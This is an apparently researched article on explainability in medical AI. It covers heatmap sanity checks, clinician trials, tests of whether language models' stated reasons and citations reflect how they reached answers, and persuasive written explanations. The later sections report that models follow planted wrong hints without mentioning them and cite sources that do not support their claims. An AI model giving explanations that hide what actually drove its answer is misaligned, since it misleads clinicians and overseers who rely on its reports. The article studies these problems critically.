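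Averaging the gradients also loses information. If a pattern raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it by the same amount on the right, its weight is zero and it disappears from the heatmap.

Most seriously, the heatmap doesn't show what the network found in the hot area. In the example, haze accounts for the heat in the upper right, but the user sees only the total. A real network has hundreds of unlabelled feature maps. Heat at the base of a lung could come from fluid, the edge of the heart, a tube or a flaw in the scanner. On a film 35 centimetres wide, each of the 14 columns covers 2.5 centimetres, enough to contain several of these. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which Grad-CAM easily locates a cat, but the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network classifies it as a tiger cat.

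To remedy this, they multiplied the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that produces fine detail. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, picks out the cat's stripes and looks much more informative. Two years later, other researchers found that such detail may have little to do with what the network has learned.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing a heatmap method by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and making the heatmap again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the heatmap stays the same, it cannot be showing what the trained network learned. In one experiment they randomized the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. In another they randomized one layer at a time.

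They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new images, this network did no better than guessing. The researchers point out that if diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed because their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomized the model's layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. Those maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model or training data. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost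 immediately, but a viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, and could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

Later work made the failures less clear-cut. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because there is little else to highlight. The researchers made pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check, highlighting whichever object determined the label. They concluded that the check gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*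 (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambling, but that results also depend on how the random weights are chosen.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the check to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) extends it to an image model built on the transformer, a newer architecture. In the transformer study, the maps changed a great deal after scrambling, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The check cannot establish that, because a program that converted the weights into a pattern of coloured dots would also pass: new weights would give new dots. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Failing is still a good reason to distrust a method for debugging, at least on images like those in the test.

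### The trial

Even a faithful heatmap helps a clinician only if she can use it to tell good advice from bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. Unlike the Pavia study of COVID-19 predictions, the trial compared people who saw predictions with explanations to people who saw predictions alone.

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed a web survey. The Hospitalist reports that 226 were assigned to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

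Each clinician worked through nine vignettes, which were written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause, and accuracy was the share of these judgements that were right. The first two vignettes came without AI, as a baseline, the next six came with AI predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. According to Miliard in *JAMA research*, three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three a deliberately biased one.

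One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to a caption in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers trained this model to predict age and then presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmap coloured the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia coloured part of the lung. The trial was therefore a favourable test for heatmaps, because the biased model had a gross fault and its heatmap pointed to it.

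Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the difference between the two results for the biased models was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mainly because specificity fell, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. Heatmaps did little to correct this.

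Accuracy with the biased models was slightly higher with heatmaps than without, so these results do not support the fear that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. But clinicians who ignored the biased models should have scored about 73%. Without heatmaps, accuracy was 11.3 points below that, and heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points.

Whether the AI helps overall depends on how often its advice is biased. Without heatmaps, the gain from the standard model outweighs the loss from the biased ones only if the standard model supplies at least 80% of the predictions. With heatmaps, the threshold is about 67%. This drop comes from differences of 1.5 and 2.2 points, and the larger of these could be chance, so the improvement would be worthwhile but may not be real.

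The trial was a web survey, so its results may not carry over to a hospital ward. The participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera and colleagues argued that time pressure would make automation bias worse in practice. But clinicians may check advice more carefully when treating a real patient, and few hospitals would keep a model that was biased in half of its cases.

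### Why the heatmaps did not warn clinicians

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the biased models' heatmaps were obvious and had expected participants to notice them. Several things could explain why the heatmaps made so little difference.

Many clinicians may not have known what to look for. In the survey, 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A clinician who does not expect a model to diagnose disease from a patient's age has little reason to see coloured vertebrae as a warning.

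Clinicians may also have read the heatmap as confirmation. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that a heatmap shows that an area mattered to the model but leaves the user to decide what in that area mattered and whether the model was right to use it. People tend to assume that the model relied on the sign they would have looked for. The argument applies most directly to a patch of colour over the lung, which might reflect an infection or something irrelevant. Coloured bones should leave less room for this mistake, but a clinician may still see a high pneumonia score, notice that the colours are somewhere on the chest and look no further.

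Users can also make sense of a heatmap by assuming the model has abilities they lack. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study of ultrasound images, describes a participant who was confused by highlighted areas full of imaging artefacts but reasoned that "you cannot analyse that area with the naked eye but maybe the algorithm can". A user who thinks this way would not see even a very strange heatmap as a reason to reject the model's advice.

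Finally, checking a heatmap takes more work than accepting the model's score. The clinician has to compare the colours with the X-ray, decide whether the highlighted area is relevant, and then make the diagnosis again without the model's help. Ud Din and colleagues mention an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

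The trial cannot settle which of these reasons is right, because it randomized whether clinicians saw heatmaps. The researchers measured awareness of bias with a survey question. To test whether it was a cause, they would have had to teach some participants about bias and compare them with the rest. Testing the confirmation account would mean asking clinicians what they thought the colours showed, and testing whether the effort of checking mattered would mean varying the time or help available.

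Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that rigorously validating models is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. In the Michigan trial, comparing the model's pneumonia scores for older and younger patients with their actual diagnoses would have exposed the bias without a heatmap.

Defenders of heatmaps reply that the maps are useful to developers even if they do not help clinicians. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that engineers use explanations for debugging, and cites a model that predicted deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM helped them find bias in a dataset, and that untrained people could use its heatmaps to pick the stronger of two networks even when both gave the same predictions.

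Developers have advantages over clinicians here. They can look at hundreds of heatmaps and notice that the bones are coloured in nearly all of them, whereas each clinician in the trial saw only three cases from a biased model. They can also test a suspicion with an experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Even so, Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations were ineffective at revealing spurious correlations. A developer who finds nothing suspicious in the heatmaps still has to test the model on new patients.

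### The Oxford reader study

Nicolson and colleagues wanted an explanation that would show what the model had found as well as where. Their model estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of the head by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images. The user sees the matching parts side by side, with heatmaps, and can reason, for example, that this fetus looks like one at 30 weeks.

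Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and its explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 days with the estimate. With explanations it was 14.3 days, a further drop that was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

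Clinicians' confidence rose slightly when explanations were added, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant. Reliance on the model did not change significantly. Clinicians' answers fell within the model's suggested range 70% of the time without explanations and 73% with them. Since everyone went through the stages in the same order, the extra confidence may have come partly from practice.

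Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six participants became more accurate and four became less accurate, two of them by more than four days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second participant wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in what the algorithm thought. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to decide who should see explanations.

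With explanations, underreliance was more than twice as common as overreliance, whereas in Michigan the main problem was overreliance. The task may partly explain the difference, because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the head, and none of the participants had been trained to do it by eye. Ten participants are too few to estimate how common each response would be elsewhere.

Explanations can slow clinicians down even when they do not change the decision. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines how they affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy and workflow. In Oxford, images took an average of 17.2 seconds without explanations and 19.6 with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but times varied so much among the ten participants that a real delay could easily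 have gone undetected. An extra 2.4 seconds is trivial for one image, though it would lengthen a full day of reading by 14%.

### Similar cases and evidence on both sides

In the 2026 review, 37 of the 51 studies used attribution methods such as heatmaps. Clinicians often said they understood and trusted these explanations, but the better studies found little effect on their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions after seeing an explanation, 31% were wrong. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

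The review also cites a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, in which heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on incorrect suggestions. The reviewers left it out of their main synthesis because people designed the explanations by hand. The experiment is therefore a poor test of any particular attribution method, but it is relevant to how radiologists respond to coloured areas, and its result agrees with the Michigan trial.

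Results were better for explanations that give clinicians something to compare. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of heatmaps, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw "judicial" explanations, which give evidence for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians reason actively. Evidence against the diagnosis also gives them specific grounds for rejecting bad advice. Grad-CAM removes this evidence when it sets negative totals to zero.

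The largest study in the review, with 118 participants, tested counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show how a scan would have to look for the model to change its answer. Participants understood and trusted these more than LIME or another attribution method, and were more satisfied with them. But the participants were not medical experts, although they are included in the review's total of 861 clinicians. Their satisfaction also doesn't show that the explanations improve diagnosis.

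The evidence for these alternatives is still limited. Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of all the studies at high risk of bias. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two of the six had positive results, the study of similar cases and the study of evidence on both sides, both run by Cabitza and colleagues. Two others had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In the mixed study, which had six clinicians, explanations based on typical examples and clinical features raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The Oxford explanations, also based on examples, did not significantly improve accuracy. Showing evidence on both sides is promising, but no trial on the scale of the Michigan one has yet tested whether it helps clinicians reject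 a biased model's advice.

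## Whether a language model's stated reasons produced its answer

A co-pilot, meaning an assistant built on a language model, explains its advice in ordinary sentences. These explanations take no training to read and can sound like an expert explaining a decision. They come in several forms, which support different claims.

A co-pilot may advise an engineer to stop a compressor and then add a rationale, such as "because vibration has reached 9 millimetres per second". A language model writes in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it, so a rationale that follows the advice had no part in producing it. The rationale may still correctly describe what did.

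A chain of thought is step-by-step text that the model writes before its answer or with it. When the chain comes first, it becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explain that this text gives the model more room for computation and helps improve accuracy. But the model might have reached the same answer from the question alone and written a chain that happens to lead there. Users often do not see the full chain. Some products hide it or display only a label such as "analysing". Others show a smaller model's summary, which may misrepresent the reasoning even if the full chain is faithful to it.

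The co-pilot may also link to a page of the compressor's manual. The engineer can open the page and check whether it sets a limit of 7 millimetres per second. This check works regardless of how the model produced its answer, but it cannot show that the model used the page.

If a model cites a vibration reading of 9 as a reason for its answer, the operator can check the gauge. The stated reasons can therefore be useful as a list of things to check, even if they didn't produce the answer.

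### Removing a reason and planting a hint

In a removal test, researchers record a model's answer and reasons, delete one of the cited findings from the question, and ask again. If the answer changes, they conclude that it depended on the finding. They can also alter the finding, for example by changing a high temperature to a normal one. The altered question reads more naturally than one with a gap, but a normal temperature is itself new evidence.

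In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the removal test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time. Doing so changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

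Wrong hints had a much larger effect. The models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations but almost never in those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Claude still followed 80% of the wrong hints, so mentioning hints did not stop it from following them.

The hint result is the stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. Their software searched for set phrases and may have missed subtle mentions of the hint, but that is unlikely to explain why it found almost none. The result shows only that the explanations omitted one influence, and the rest of the text may have described other influences correctly. Few patient records state outright which answer is correct, though a referral letter with a wrong diagnosis comes close.

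The removal result is harder to interpret. Suppose the co-pilot would advise a shutdown either for high vibration or for metal particles in the oil, and this compressor has both. The co-pilot cites both findings, so its explanation is completely faithful. If researchers delete either finding alone, the other is still enough for a shutdown and the advice does not change. The test therefore counts both findings as unused and gives the explanation a score of zero. Occlusion, described earlier for sensor readings, fails in the same way.

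Deleting both findings together would show that the advice depends on them, but with five cited findings there are 31 possible combinations to delete. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses interactions between steps and therefore gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence. Such interactions are especially likely to be missed in medical exam questions, which often describe several signs of the same disease.

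Removing a finding can also make it look important when the model didn't use it, because the deletion may garble the question or the model may give a different answer the second time. The prediction test described in the first section works better when findings are redundant. Given an explanation that either finding alone would be enough, an observer can correctly predict that deleting one won't change the answer.

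Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they take as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But in their own results, average accuracy fell by one to five points after removals. Their claim compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers, so a few lucky changes could make the first share high.

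### The experiment in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied the removal test to six models, using 150 MedQA questions. Two, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B, are specialised for medicine. The others were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. None of the six was among the most capable models of 2026.

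Each model answered the question and named five clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of removals that changed the answer:

CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of cited concepts and A(q) is the model's answer to question *q*. If three of five removals change the answer, the score is 0.6. Bolla and colleagues report an overall score of 23.3%, although the scores they list for the six models average 25%.

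They also asked each model each question ten times in its original wording and three more times in paraphrases written by GPT-4o-mini. The table below shows these results alongside the removal scores.

| Model | Correct answers | Repeats with a different answer | Paraphrases that changed the answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 17% | 30% | 28% |
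| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 82% | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 27% | 51% | 28% |

Scores varied with the type of concept. Removing a cited symptom changed the answer in 19.2% of cases (30 of 156), and removing a cited anatomical finding did so in 31.8% (54 of 170). Pathology, diagnostic tests and treatment fell in between, at 21.2%, 26.1% and 31.1%. Bolla and colleagues advise caution with explanations that rest on symptoms, but the lower rate for symptoms could reflect redundancy in the cases. A case that lists fever, cough and chills still suggests an infection when one of them is removed, whereas a case may mention an anatomical defect only once.

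The paper illustrates the method with a question about a newborn girl who has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which further finding was most likely, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts: the facial abnormalities, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and hypoparathyroidism.

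Removing the facial abnormalities or the mother's substance use left the answer unchanged, so Bolla and colleagues class both as rationalisations that the model cited without using. Removing the heart defect changed the answer to a sign of a blocked intestine. The label "rationalisation" may be too harsh for the facial abnormalities, which fit the same syndrome as the heart defect. A doctor might reasonably list them as supporting evidence even if the heart defect alone would have been enough to reach the answer.

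The researchers also count DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as causes of the answer, which is puzzling. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case as the paper prints it. If the software found nothing to delete, the answer changed by chance. Hypoparathyroidism appears only as the answer option the model chose, and deleting that option would have forced a change. One of the three paraphrases also made GPT-4o-mini choose a different diagnosis for the same newborn, even though nothing had been removed. The score of 0.6 for this explanation is therefore not very informative.

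### Why unstable answers score well

Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are misleading signs of faithfulness. Correct answers had an average faithfulness score of 0.212, against 0.398 for incorrect ones. Scores also tended to be lower on questions that the models answered more consistently (correlation −0.47).

The way the score works could explain much of this. A model that picked one of the five options at random each time and cited any five words from the question would score 0.8, because its answer would change four times out of five when researchers deleted a word and asked again. A perfect diagnostician with three findings in every case, each enough for the diagnosis, would score zero, because deleting one would not change the answer. Models' answers are also likely to vary most on the questions they get wrong, which would raise the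 score for incorrect answers.

To separate the effect of removal from chance, researchers need to repeat the procedure with nothing removed. Bolla and colleagues do not report such a control. The repeated runs give a rough idea of what it would show, since about 12% of answers to the same question differed. Those runs used a setting that allows the output to vary, so chance would affect the removal results less if the removals used a steadier setting.

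Paraphrasing the question changed 22.5% of answers on average, nearly as many as removing a cited concept. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, it changed more answers than removal did. Paraphrasing is an imperfect control because it alters the whole question, and GPT-4o-mini may have dropped a detail when rewording it. Still, readers cannot tell from these three models' scores whether the cited concepts or the new wording mattered.

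Instability does not explain all of the changed answers. DeepSeek and MiniMax were about equally stable, yet removing cited concepts changed 33% of DeepSeek's answers and 13% of MiniMax's. DeepSeek and MedGemma also changed their answers more than twice as often after removals as after paraphrases, which suggests that some of the concepts they cited did matter. It would help to know how often their answers change when researchers remove findings the models did not cite. If those removals changed answers just as often, the stated reasons would not show what the answers depended on.

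The evidence on agreement between models has a different weakness, which is that a single model's reasons varied about as much between runs as reasons varied between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common score 11%. Each model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% from one run to the next. Wording may explain part of the low overlap, if the comparison treated "cleft palate" and "facial abnormalities" as unrelated.

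The paper's more modest claim, that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, is right, and was already clear from the X-ray networks that read side markers. But the experiment does not establish that correct or consistent answers come with less faithful reasons. A hospital that chose a co-pilot by its removal score alone might get one whose answers are erratic.

### Chains of thought as evidence of reasoning

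Research on the faithfulness of chains of thought took shape in 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that the position of the right answer in example questions could influence a model's answer without its explanation mentioning this. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the chain itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing steps, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. If a mistake inserted halfway through does not change the answer, the model did not rely on that step. Deleting a finding from the question cannot establish this, because it tests whether the answer depends on the finding, not whether the written step influenced it.

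Early results may not apply to newer models. Afolabi and colleagues repeated the position test with three example questions whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the next question was not B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

The same experiment showed that explicit hints still sway models, which remains some of the clearest evidence against treating chains of thought as complete records. *Lie to Me* also cites research that found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary use, without planted hints. In a 2025 study that Afolabi and colleagues describe, Bedi and colleagues replaced the right answer to medical questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy dropped substantially in every model, which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiar patterns. But ruling out every other option is harder than recognising the right one, so the drop may overstate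 that reliance.

However, chains of thought improve accuracy, so at least some of them must affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists a reply whose title includes the claim that a chain "can be faithful without hint verbalization". For example, a hint might lead a model to consider a diagnosis that it then supports with genuine steps. The chain would omit the hint but describe the steps correctly. A doctor could learn something from such a chain about whether the model worked through the laboratory results, but could not learn everything that influenced the answer.

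*Lie to Me* finds that faithfulness also varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning chain. Results on exam questions, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model's stated reasons will be on a hospital's own records.

For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by having the model translate the question into a short computer program and then running it. The result follows from the program, which anyone able to read code can inspect. This would suit calculating a drug dose from body weight or a bearing's remaining life from a formula, though the model might still mistranslate the question. It does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

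Developers now generally describe chains of thought as useful for monitoring a model, but not as a complete or dependable account of how it reached its answer. Lack and colleagues go further and argue that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons. This is a strong argument against treating a chain of thought as a record of the model's workings, but a weaker one against an engineer reading "vibration has reached 9" and checking the gauge.

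### Whether cited sources support the answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision being made.

Invented sources have become a smaller part of the problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions and found that nearly all the papers cited by two of the models existed, but this was not true of the third. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

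Estimates of how often sources support a model's answers differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and found that 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, but nearly half of responses lacked full support, because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported.

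*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) checked language models' medical answers sentence by sentence against the abstracts they cited, and found support for only 27% to 41% of citations. Giving the models the right documents improved the answers but hardly improved the citations, so better searching may not solve the problem of unsupported citations.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models passages from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them 222 questions answerable from the guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to each claim so that a doctor could check it on the spot. The share of claims whose quotation was exact and supported every detail ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1-mini to 78.3% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98% of its claims, but only 37.1% of its claims had full support.

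Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim. Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 milligrams of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A doctor who glances at the quotation will find almost everything she expects and may assume that the guideline gives the timing too.

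Such details may still be correct. When the researchers had another model search the passages that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues also note that even a fully supported claim may be clinically wrong, because the guideline may be out of date. The conditions favoured the models, because every question had an answer in the material provided.

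Citations in a mass-market product can be less reliable. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,610 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined the AI-generated summaries above the search results (AI Overviews). After correcting for errors by their checking software, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

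Of the overviews for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, 17.6% also cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. According to research that Lack and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of searchers click through to check a summary.

A reader's impression of how easily an answer can be checked is a poor substitute for opening the source. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared pairs of answers to clinical questions. Their agreement on which answer was easier to verify was only 9%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. One reason may be that about two thirds of the physicians saw the answers without citations.

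Studies have had mixed results on whether an answer is more likely to be right when a source supports it. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between an overview's accuracy, judged against physicians' criteria, and the support for its statements. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a strong relation for CORA, a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians judged that 60.6% of its individual citations supported its answers. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% when none did.

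The quality of the sources may explain the difference, since a dermatology textbook that supports an answer is good evidence for it, but a commercial health page can support a mistake. The physicians may also have been more likely to call a citation supportive when they already believed the answer, although the researchers told them to judge the two separately. Even with a supportive citation, CORA was wrong about 7% of the time. Those errors are hard to catch. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had initially been right, they kept their own answer in only 34.8% of cases if a citation seemed to support CORA, compared with 92% if none did.

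## Written explanations: trials in dermatology and radiology

A written reason can change a reader's mind whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. Two trials published in 2026 measured this effect. In one, written explanations made lay people follow both right and wrong advice more often, while wrong advice had little effect on physicians' accuracy. In the other, radiologists did best when the AI system gave its reasoning step by step, and the researchers concluded that this had helped the radiologists catch the system's errors. The finding about lay people is the best supported. The claims about physicians and radiologists depend heavily on how the researchers counted errors, and each participant saw only a few errors.

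### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 623 people who had no medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title on 4 August 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department, reports a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for the published version. Both figures agree with the preprint.

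Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They first read a tutorial on the usual warning signs, such as an asymmetric shape, an irregular border and several colours. Each person judged 12 photographs, half of them showing dark skin, with advice from an image classifier. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on ten of each participant's 12, close to its real accuracy.

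One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Other groups saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs from the training data, or a few bullet points.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the text but had no part in the diagnosis. The researchers sent it the photograph and the classifier's label, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so its text could match what the classifier had based its label on only by coincidence. The prompt also told it to skip warning signs without visual evidence and list only those it was certain of, which excluded signs that counted against the diagnosis. The similar photographs were one-sided too, because all three had the same label as the prediction.

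The trial also varied when participants saw the advice. Half of them judged each photograph, then saw the advice and judged again. The other half saw the photograph and the advice together, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

### Better on average, worse with wrong advice

With AI advice, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because they correctly identified more of the harmless moles. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for each display.

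| Display | Right advice | Wrong advice | All advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations gave the best average results but the largest losses when the advice was wrong, much like the explanations in the first section's hundred hypothetical cases. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they increased the gain from right advice by 56% and the loss from wrong advice by 45%. Because the two increases are similar, the text seems to have made all advice more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad.

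As in the invented example, whether that is worthwhile depends on *p*, the share of cases in which the AI is right. Adding text to the bare prediction gains 4.8 points on right advice and loses 6.5 on wrong advice, so text raises average accuracy only if

4.8 × *p* > 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 0.58, and in the trial it was 0.83. The calculation assumes that people would follow a worse classifier just as readily, but they might not if they noticed its errors.

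Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Someone who wrongly believes that a mole is cancerous makes an unnecessary appointment, but someone who wrongly believes that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor until it has spread. In the trial, text added 3.7 correct answers for every one it removed. If each mistake caused by wrong advice did four times as much harm as each mistake prevented by right advice, text would do more harm than good.

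These estimates are less precise than they look in the table, because each participant saw only two errors. After statistical adjustment, the loss was 4.8 points larger with text than with the bare prediction (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Accuracy across all advice did not differ significantly between the displays. But both the gains and the losses grew steadily from the bare prediction to text, which would be surprising if the displays made no difference.

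### Why true statements can mislead

Three dermatologists rated the heatmaps, similar photographs and texts for correctness and usefulness. Text they rated poorly still persuaded lay people. When the classifier was right, poorly rated text raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than poorly rated heatmaps and by 9.2 points more than poorly rated sets of photographs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

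GPT-4V's explanations rarely included warning signs that were entirely absent. More often, the signs were faint or only partly present. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and participants read that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone who looks at such a mole can find some asymmetry and will probably feel they have checked the diagnosis.

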